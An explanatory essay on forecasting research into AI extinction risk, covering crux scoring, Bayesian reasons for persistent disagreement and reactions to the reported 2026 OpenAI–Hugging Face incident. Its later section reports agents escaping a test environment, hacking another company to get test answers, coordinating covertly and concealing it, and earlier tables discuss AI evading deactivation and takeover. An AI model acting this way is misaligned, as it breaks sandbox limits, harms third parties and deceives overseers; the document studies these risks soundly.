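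In all, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three cited news about policy or public attention. One had found that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less deadly for other human species than expected. One gave no reason. The last now thought it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone, which lowered the forecast under the project's definition but gives little reason to be less concerned about AI.

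Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their forecasts had told an opponent that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the sceptic's mind, almost certainly towards more worry. The sceptic then realised that expecting to be more worried later meant the current forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. Another sceptic doubled a forecast because most people's forecasts were higher.

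The experiment had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring without joining the debate. The concerned members of such a group might have changed their views just as much.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the tournament preferred the explanation that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other properly or didn't understand each other's arguments.

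At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, concerned participants wrote, as the sceptics had, that killing every human is very hard, that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly listed the other side's arguments as the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. One sceptic, Blake (all the participants' names are aliases), entered into the exercise fully enough to complain about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

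A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' lists left out one of the concerned participants' arguments, that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who listed it, so the sceptics may have left it out because they seldom heard it.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers judged the summaries themselves instead of asking participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Of the 11 sceptics, seven were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

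The preparation was also lopsided. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation in the case for scepticism. The project is therefore a decent test of whether sceptics simply haven't heard the case for concern, since these sceptics had heard it for 80 hours. It is a weaker test of whether concerned people spend too much time with others who agree with them.

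### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree much more once they know how those things turn out. Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four questions.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their credence in such a catastrophe. A crux scores low if a "yes" would change that credence a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if neither answer would change it much.

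Let U be the claim that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C the crux. P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. Then:

- value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))
- D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a new credence q is from an old credence p, and is zero when they are equal. The researchers use logarithms, here to base 10, to give changes among small probabilities more weight than subtraction would, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

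Rosenberg and colleagues work through an example that happens to fit Maureen, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Suppose she thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it could. She would then have to lower her estimate to 15.7% if it couldn't, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average her current 20%.

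- If yes: D = 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797
- If no: D = 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.00266
- Value of information = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

The best possible question, one whose answer would tell Maureen for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, would score 0.217 for her. The question about copying and shutdown scores about 2% of that.

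For Pavel, at 0.2%, even the oracle scores only 0.006, because it would almost certainly confirm what he already believes. He also can't consistently give himself more than a 1% chance of one day agreeing with Maureen's 20%, because his credence today would then have to be higher than 0.2%. So a consistent sceptic can't expect to be persuaded, however open-minded they are.

### What would change their minds

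The table lists some of the highest-scoring questions for 2030, with each score given as a share of what an oracle would be worth to the median person in each group.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
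| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become confident that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Each group's best question asked whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. A superforecaster may instead reason that if other superforecasters are alarmed in 2030, something alarming has probably happened. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect them at all. One of them, Gus, explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

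Otherwise, concerned participants wanted to know whether anyone would solve alignment, while sceptics wanted to know whether AI would do something dangerous or whether anyone would invent a weapon that could kill everybody.

Several questions about topics often in the news had zero value for the median person on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. The question about peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence also had zero value, although both groups thought the idea was important. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and one objected that the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

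Individuals did better with questions that suited them. The median concerned participant's best question on the whole list was worth 5.3% as much as an oracle, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%.

### Why the best question would close only a twentieth of the gap

A question can be informative without bringing people's views closer together, so the researchers used a second score, the value of discrimination. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

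The highest-scoring crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. It was the top crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the quick and the careful version of the question. The pair with the median score on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

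| | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Catastrophe if they do | Catastrophe if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake barely moves. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19 points. The researchers combined their forecasts of whether evaluators will find the abilities into a single probability of about 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or 21.7 points with unrounded figures, which is one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the researchers prefer, the expected reduction is 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points.

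Even the best of 250 ideas achieved little, and the arithmetic makes it hard to do better. Yael's two possible future credences average out at her present one, so she expects no change on average. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake gives evaluators a lower chance of finding the abilities than Yael does, and the combined probability leans toward his. A crux closes a large gap in expectation only if people strongly disagree about whether it will happen and largely agree about what it would mean, whereas Blake and Yael disagree mostly about what it would mean.

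The median sceptic looks more persuadable than Blake. They would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. Sceptics would also go above 1% if AI caused two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first, but they thought this even less likely. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 is a step towards the kind of real-world demonstration they asked for, though the METR question also requires AI to be able to acquire resources and evade deactivation.

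The wording of that question is open to dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on another forum, LessWrong, objected that one of the detailed criteria was far harder to meet than the others. The reader thought that meeting it would take the equivalent of a team of human engineers if the model was large and built to run on specialised hardware. Two people can also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality.

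Other obstacles were specific to this project. Seven years is a short part of the time until 2100, and nobody forecast what they would think if several cruxes happened together. If AI can evade shutdown, it can probably also write and release better AI, so such surprises would tend to come together. The answers to ten related questions might close far more of the gap than the answer to any one of them.

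People also may not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Some may have reasoned that the disasters would finally make governments act. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy news.

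### The next thousand years

The third explanation, that the groups have different long-term expectations, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%, so the disagreement did not come from sceptics expecting AI to stay weak.

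At a participant's suggestion, the researchers then asked about a wider group of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
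| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

So the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of something terrible within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because the median in each row can come from a different person.)

This near-agreement is the project's most surprising result, but it comes from both widening the definition and extending the deadline. The wider definition alone cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates for 2100 from about 170 to less than 5, and the later deadline accounts for the rest of the narrowing. Sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI in ways that badly damaged human well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The groups were furthest apart on whether an AI would deliberately kill everyone by then, which concerned participants gave a 12% chance and sceptics about 0.02%.

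Only part of that gap came from disagreement about how hard it would be to kill the last few people. When the researchers asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Participants also estimated when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some people in both groups didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

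Since sceptics expected very capable AI this century, the researchers called three of them to ask what would happen in the remaining 350 years. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that physical work would be harder for machines than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because governments had decided against it. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail humans, and that AI able to do research would speed up all later developments.

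Even within each group, participants agreed little about what a given future, such as one with rapid economic growth, would mean. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every sceptic that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, with medians of 43% and 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

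Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the 30% and 40% are best read as descriptions of attitudes. Those attitudes matter for policy. Many sceptics found their own numbers alarming. One said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Several sceptics were plainly not complacent, which someone who read only the 0.12% would miss.

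### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation was that the two groups had different general worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants more often started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A concerned participant called Teshi said that sceptics get a low probability of extinction because they multiply the chances of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people get a low probability of survival because they multiply the chances of all the things that must go right.

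The evidence here is thinner than for the other three because it consists of remarks that participants made while arguing about AI. The researchers infer a difference in worldview partly from how little the groups learned from each other, reasoning that new facts should have changed the groups' minds if they disagreed only about facts. But eight weeks of conversation produced few new facts about the future, so the groups had little to learn.

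A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that unless concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects, their trust in this one isn't a worldview and may be special pleading. Another commenter suggested an innocent reason for the long argument. Anyone who predicts a break with the past needs several steps to explain why, the commenter said, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened. The project's results don't settle which commenter is right, because it covered only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to repeat it on another topic.

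They also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met their deadlines more often, and wondered whether personality played a part. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and presumably became so by spending a long time on questions.

### Who took part, and who paid

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% can't be cited as the views of forecasters and experts in general. The choice of sceptics probably also made convergence less likely, because they had kept their forecasts below 1% in a tournament designed to encourage persuasion. Anyone the tournament had convinced would not have qualified.

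Open Philanthropy's role also invites suspicion that it tilted the project towards concern. The foundation funds work on AI safety and paid for the project. It recommended many of the concerned participants through its staff, who also supplied some of the reading list. If there was a tilt, it did little to persuade the sceptics, whose median moved by two hundredths of a percentage point. The recommendations also answered a complaint that nobody in the tournament could make the case for concern well. A sceptic could still object that an ally of the concerned side helped choose its participants, and that the sceptics, who were chosen for being collaborative as well as careful, included nobody as combative as LeCun.

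The groups were also small, with only 11 people on each side. To check their rankings, the researchers drew thousands of imaginary groups from those 11, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top in almost every draw. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in roughly three-quarters of the draws, but the order of most of the others was mostly noise. This method shows how fragile a ranking is, but it can't correct for the 11 people being unusual.

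Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations like these. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars from other fields who had taken part in one, about a third said their collaboration had changed someone's beliefs.

The same commenter who suspected special pleading concluded that if an argument can't move a group of smart people with good forecasting records from one in a thousand to even one in fifty, it probably isn't a good argument. This reasoning has some force, particularly since superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have a lot to lose. But it assumes that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI. In one well-known comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

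### How the forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and most participants had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

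| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters were clearly worse at forecasting AI, but this does not show that they are also wrong about extinction. First, the four results are nearly a single test, since a person who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all of them. Second, sceptics in the second project already expected AI to overtake humans at most mental work. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%, and the median sceptic said that solving them would have no bearing on the risk.

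The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

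The experts and forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

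The correlations between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor people concerned about existential risk can therefore claim that the best forecasters tend to agree with them.

Many more questions will be resolved in 2030, including most of the cruxes from the second project. One question from the tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

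## Why the same evidence can leave two careful people apart

In 2030 both sides will see how the remaining forecasts turned out, and each may take the results as support for what it already thought. Stubbornness or group loyalty could explain that, but two people can also reason carefully and honestly from the same evidence and still disagree widely.

### Aumann's theorem

Under ideal conditions, two careful people can't disagree about a claim. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior for a claim, and their posteriors (their credences after taking account of what each has learned) are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have learned quite different things.

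This card example is adapted from an abstract one in the paper. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Maureen and Pavel how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Maureen has learned only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Pavel only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of hint the other received. The card is the 1. Maureen knows it is low, so she puts the chance at 1/2, while Pavel knows only that it isn't the 4, so he puts it at 1/3.

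Each can work out the other's number, and they still disagree. But the numbers aren't yet common knowledge, because Pavel thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Maureen couldn't rule out the 4 and so couldn't know his number. They can reach agreement by announcing their numbers. Pavel announces 1/3, which rules out the 4. If the card were the 3, Maureen would now know it and drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Pavel learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well.

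The general proof uses the same idea. When the two people stop talking, both know that the truth lies in a certain set of possibilities (here, cards 1 and 2), and both know that they both know this. Maureen would have the same posterior whatever she had learned within that set, so her posterior must equal the claim's probability across the whole set. The same is true of Pavel's posterior. Because they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their posteriors are equal.

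Maureen and Pavel agreed without telling each other their hints because each treated the other's number as evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". The AI debate doesn't meet the strong assumptions that they say Aumann's result needs.

The shared prior is the most doubtful assumption of Aumann's theorem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) singles it out as a problem for applying the theorem to real disputes. In the eight-week project, the two sides judged the future by different parts of the past. Each side already knew the other's examples, so swapping them changed nothing. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational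 basis for different credences. Aumann wondered whether his own theorem counted against this view, since people who respect each other do keep disagreeing.

He also saw a way to defend Harsanyi's view: people may respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic bias. Such suspicion breaks another condition for agreement, because a number is evidence only to someone who trusts the reasoning behind it. Gus, one of the sceptics in that project, gave no weight to the future opinions of alignment researchers.

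Two people who trust each other can exchange probabilities without learning how much evidence the other has. Aumann imagines two people who each toss the same coin in private and then state the chance that the next toss will be heads. Someone who began with no idea how biased the coin was would say 2/3 after a single head, and also after three heads and a tail. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person had may reasonably give more weight to their own. By Aumann's theorem, further exchanges would eventually bring them together, but only if they drew every correct inference from every revision. With AI, nobody could even say how many tosses the evidence behind a 20% credence is equivalent to.

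### One piece of evidence, two priors

So suppose two people with different priors see the same evidence and agree completely about what it means. Bayes' rule gives the credence each should then have. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

At the end of the eight-week project, the median probability given to an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics. Two people with those estimates might see something happen that both consider five times as likely if AI is going to cause such a catastrophe as if it isn't.

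- Concerned: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is a credence of about 56%.
- Sceptical: 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012, and 5 × 0.0012 = 0.006, which is a credence of about 0.6%.

Both people's odds have moved in the same direction and by the same factor, yet the gap between their credences has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. A journalist who compared the two gaps might well report that the event had polarised opinion. But the ratio of the credences has fallen from about 167 to 93, so another journalist could report that the two people were converging.

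To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. A single event is unlikely to provide that. Even an event certain to happen before a catastrophe would need less than a 0.5% chance of happening otherwise, and most alarming things that AI does could easily happen in a world that turns out fine. The sceptic could still reach 20% in stages. The table shows the effect of several pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5.

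| Pieces of evidence | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6% | 55 |
| 2 | 86% | 2.9% | 83 |
| 3 | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 43% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 79% | 21 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 95% | 5 |

The gap between the two people's estimates widens over the first three steps, even though they are on their way to near-agreement. So a growing gap doesn't show that either of them is being unreasonable. Reassuring evidence would shrink the gap from the start. If both thought a piece of evidence was five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, it would lower the concerned person's estimate to about 5% and the sceptic's to about 0.02%.

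The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Four news reports about one accident are one piece of evidence, and four accidents with the same cause may not be much stronger evidence than one. It also assumes that the two people agree on the ratio for each piece, which they often don't.

### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give a simple example of how the ratio can differ. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. Their beliefs move in opposite directions even though they agree about chess and about what is on the board.

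If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and people agree on how it does, they must all shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. If it also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white, their beliefs can move apart without any mistake in reasoning. Jern and colleagues generated thousands of random cases that included such a factor, and the two imaginary people moved apart in roughly 5 to 12% of them.

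A 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous resembles the AI debate. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was dangerous. Plous attributed this to bias, but Jern and colleagues suggest that it could have been rational. People who think breakdowns are inevitable and judge a plant by whether it contains them could take the incident as evidence of safety, while people who think a safe plant shouldn't break down at all could take it as evidence of danger.

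The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the concerned person and the sceptic hear of an accident in which an AI system did something its makers didn't intend and somebody stopped it. They consider two views of such accidents. The first is that technologies that end up safe have many small accidents along the way, which help engineers find and fix faults, while a technology heading for disaster is more likely to look fine until it is too late. The second is that accidents are a symptom of methods that don't work. Both people accept the following invented figures.

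| If this view is right | Chance of such an accident if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents teach engineers | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Accidents are a symptom | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The sceptic is 90% sure of the first view, and the concerned person is 90% sure of the second. Averaging the rows with those weights gives the sceptic a ratio of 35 to 56, or about 0.6, and the concerned person a ratio of 75 to 24, or about 3.1. After the accident, the sceptic's estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.075%, and the concerned person's rises from 20% to 44%. Neither has made an error, and they agree on every number in the table.

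If an accident lowers the sceptic's credence, a period without one has to raise it, in this case to about 0.18%. The concerned person's credence would have to fall to under 8% if no accident came. Someone who is reassured both by accidents and by their absence, or alarmed by both, isn't following Bayes' rule. Before the next incident, each side can therefore ask the other what they would conclude if nothing happened.

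That is close to an objection by the philosopher Kevin Dorst. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that, by standard probability theory, people who can predict that they will come away from the next incident more convinced should be more convinced already. Accounts like that of Jern and colleagues explain how one accident can drive two people apart, but not how two people could rationally foresee it. (Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to give up part of the standard theory to say so.)

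The fact that people could be reasoning this way also doesn't show that they are. Jern and colleagues tested whether people do with 417 participants online, who saw a chart of how common four diseases were, made a tentative diagnosis, and then read two contradictory test results. In one version, the right response was to dismiss the less likely result and become more confident. Of the people reminded that the two tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% did so, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. So some people do reason this way, but it doesn't come naturally to many, even with the numbers in front of them.

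### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had got out of their test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Within days people cited this both as proof that AI can escape human control and as proof that OpenAI can't run a test properly.

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes several people who took the first view. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, stressed that no human had directed the agents or intended the hack, and that it did real harm. He saw this as clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build more powerful agents safely. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the hack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its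 makers didn't intend. Concerned researchers had been predicting this kind of behaviour for years, and Stuart Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching robot has much the same problem.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, took the second view. He told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that the agents hadn't broken out of anything. The test environment had failed, he said, and the words that came to mind were "incompetence and negligence". OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety controls on purpose. Kaplan thinks that was reasonable in a test, but compares it to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel. He puts extinction on a level with aliens landing tomorrow, but he doesn't think AI is harmless. He compares it to a toy that turns out to be a choking hazard, which calls for proper testing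 and controls.

Kaplan and Hobbhahn disagree much less about what happened than about its likelihood ratio. If Kaplan is right, a badly built test with the controls off would have ended this way whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, so the ratio is close to 1. Hobbhahn thinks such an event is to be expected if nobody knows how to control these systems, and is less likely otherwise. Kaplan's prior also matters. If Kaplan really considers extinction by AI as unlikely as an alien landing, even a ratio of 5 would make no noticeable difference to that estimate.

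The two sides can agree that a company was negligent and still move further apart on AI risk. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" as it tried to catch up with Anthropic, and that the hack didn't surprise its staff. Newport finds this reassuring about AI, though not about OpenAI, because he sees a careless company whose software did what it was built to do, which was break into servers. But people concerned about AI risk have always counted careless companies in a hurry among their main reasons for worry, and they think a company that carries on despite a warning makes catastrophe more likely. So the third factor here, the equivalent of who is playing white, is probably whether companies become more careful after an accident.

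A similar disagreement concerns whether the agents were doing what they were told. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes some comfort because, as he sees it, the system was following instructions and only trying to cheat on a test, and hadn't set itself a goal. He also expects more incidents like it. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, responds to the general argument that the agents followed instructions. He says they disobeyed, because the test had told them to use the intended method. They obeyed only in the sense that they did what their training rewarded, and he thinks that is the whole problem.

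Alexander is also puzzled that anyone changed their mind. Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and Alexander thinks someone who had read as much about AI risk as Altman should have seen it coming. He has a point under Bayes' rule, because an event you were certain would happen can't change your credence when it does. Newport and Alexander both think nothing surprising happened, so each keeps his earlier opinion.

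The hack should have changed the views of people who were unsure. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post by a long-time reader of arguments about AI risk, describes one such change. The writer had found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022, but deep down had doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. The hack removed much of that doubt. It is hard to say whether it provided new evidence or made an old argument sink in, and a person's credence would rise either way.

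Tyler Cowen took the hack's limited damage as reassuring evidence. Alexander objected that a mild cough is no reason to relax if it is the first symptom of cancer, and that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is a poor guide to what is coming. These comparisons rely on knowing how cancers and hurricanes usually develop, which people have learned from thousands of earlier cases. Nobody has watched an AI incident grow into a catastrophe, and Cowen and Alexander would have to settle whether that can happen before they could agree on what the limited damage means. Alexander's stronger argument is that AI systems keep getting better at hacking, so the next incident could easily do more harm.

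Not every concerned person gave the hack a high ratio. In a post that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned against citing the hack as proof that present alignment methods fail, because OpenAI may not have used them on some of the models involved. He thought people who overclaimed might look foolish when more facts came out.

More facts came out in late August, when outside researchers reported that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the hack on message boards they had built without permission, and had tried to cover it up. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with earlier hacks this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Yet after a later reconstruction, the policy analyst Anselm Küsters decided in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case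 was better described as an organisational failure. He had first read it as an AI chasing its reward by any available means. In October Kaplan was still arguing that the "doomers" were wrong, this time to Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

People disagree partly because the incident is evidence about several claims, and they focus on different ones. It is strong evidence that today's agents will break rules to pass a test if nothing stops them, and Kaplan is unlikely to deny that the software did so. It is weak evidence that alignment training can't prevent this, for the reason Shlegeris gives. Its implications for extinction depend on steps that nobody has observed.

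The two readings lead to different predictions. If bad test environments are the problem, incidents should become rarer as companies fix those environments. If nobody knows how to control the agents, incidents should continue despite the fixes. According to The Nation, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their agents also hacked other companies. That counts against blaming one careless company, though all three may have been careless.

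### Arguments with many steps

It takes a long argument to get from a hacked website to the end of humanity. Someone has to build AI far more capable than people, the AI has to have goals its makers didn't intend, they have to deploy it anyway, it has to gain power, people have to fail to stop it, and the result has to be permanent. If each of these six steps has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the conclusion is unlikely even though each step is more likely than not.

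The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Long chains also magnify disagreement. Someone who gives each of six steps a 76% probability ends up at about 20% overall, while someone who gives each step 33% ends up at about 0.12%. The two distant medians from the eight-week project could therefore come from ordinary disagreements that all point the same way, with no dramatic difference at any single step.

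People commonly make two mistakes when multiplying the probabilities, and both make the answer too low. The first is to estimate each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already gained a great deal of power against its makers' wishes, it is probably hard to stop, so the later steps should get higher probabilities. The second is to count only one route to catastrophe. Three independent routes, each with a 12% chance, would together give a chance of a little under a third. On the other hand, a detailed chain of steps tends to sound more convincing than it should, and people who write out a six-step story may not notice how much could go differently.

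Concerned people also reply more directly that survival may need many things to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if six conditions hold, including that developers solve alignment, companies use the solution, governments enforce it, and nobody steals a dangerous model. If each condition has a 70% chance given the others, the same arithmetic as before gives the opposite answer, with a 12% chance of survival and an 88% chance of catastrophe.

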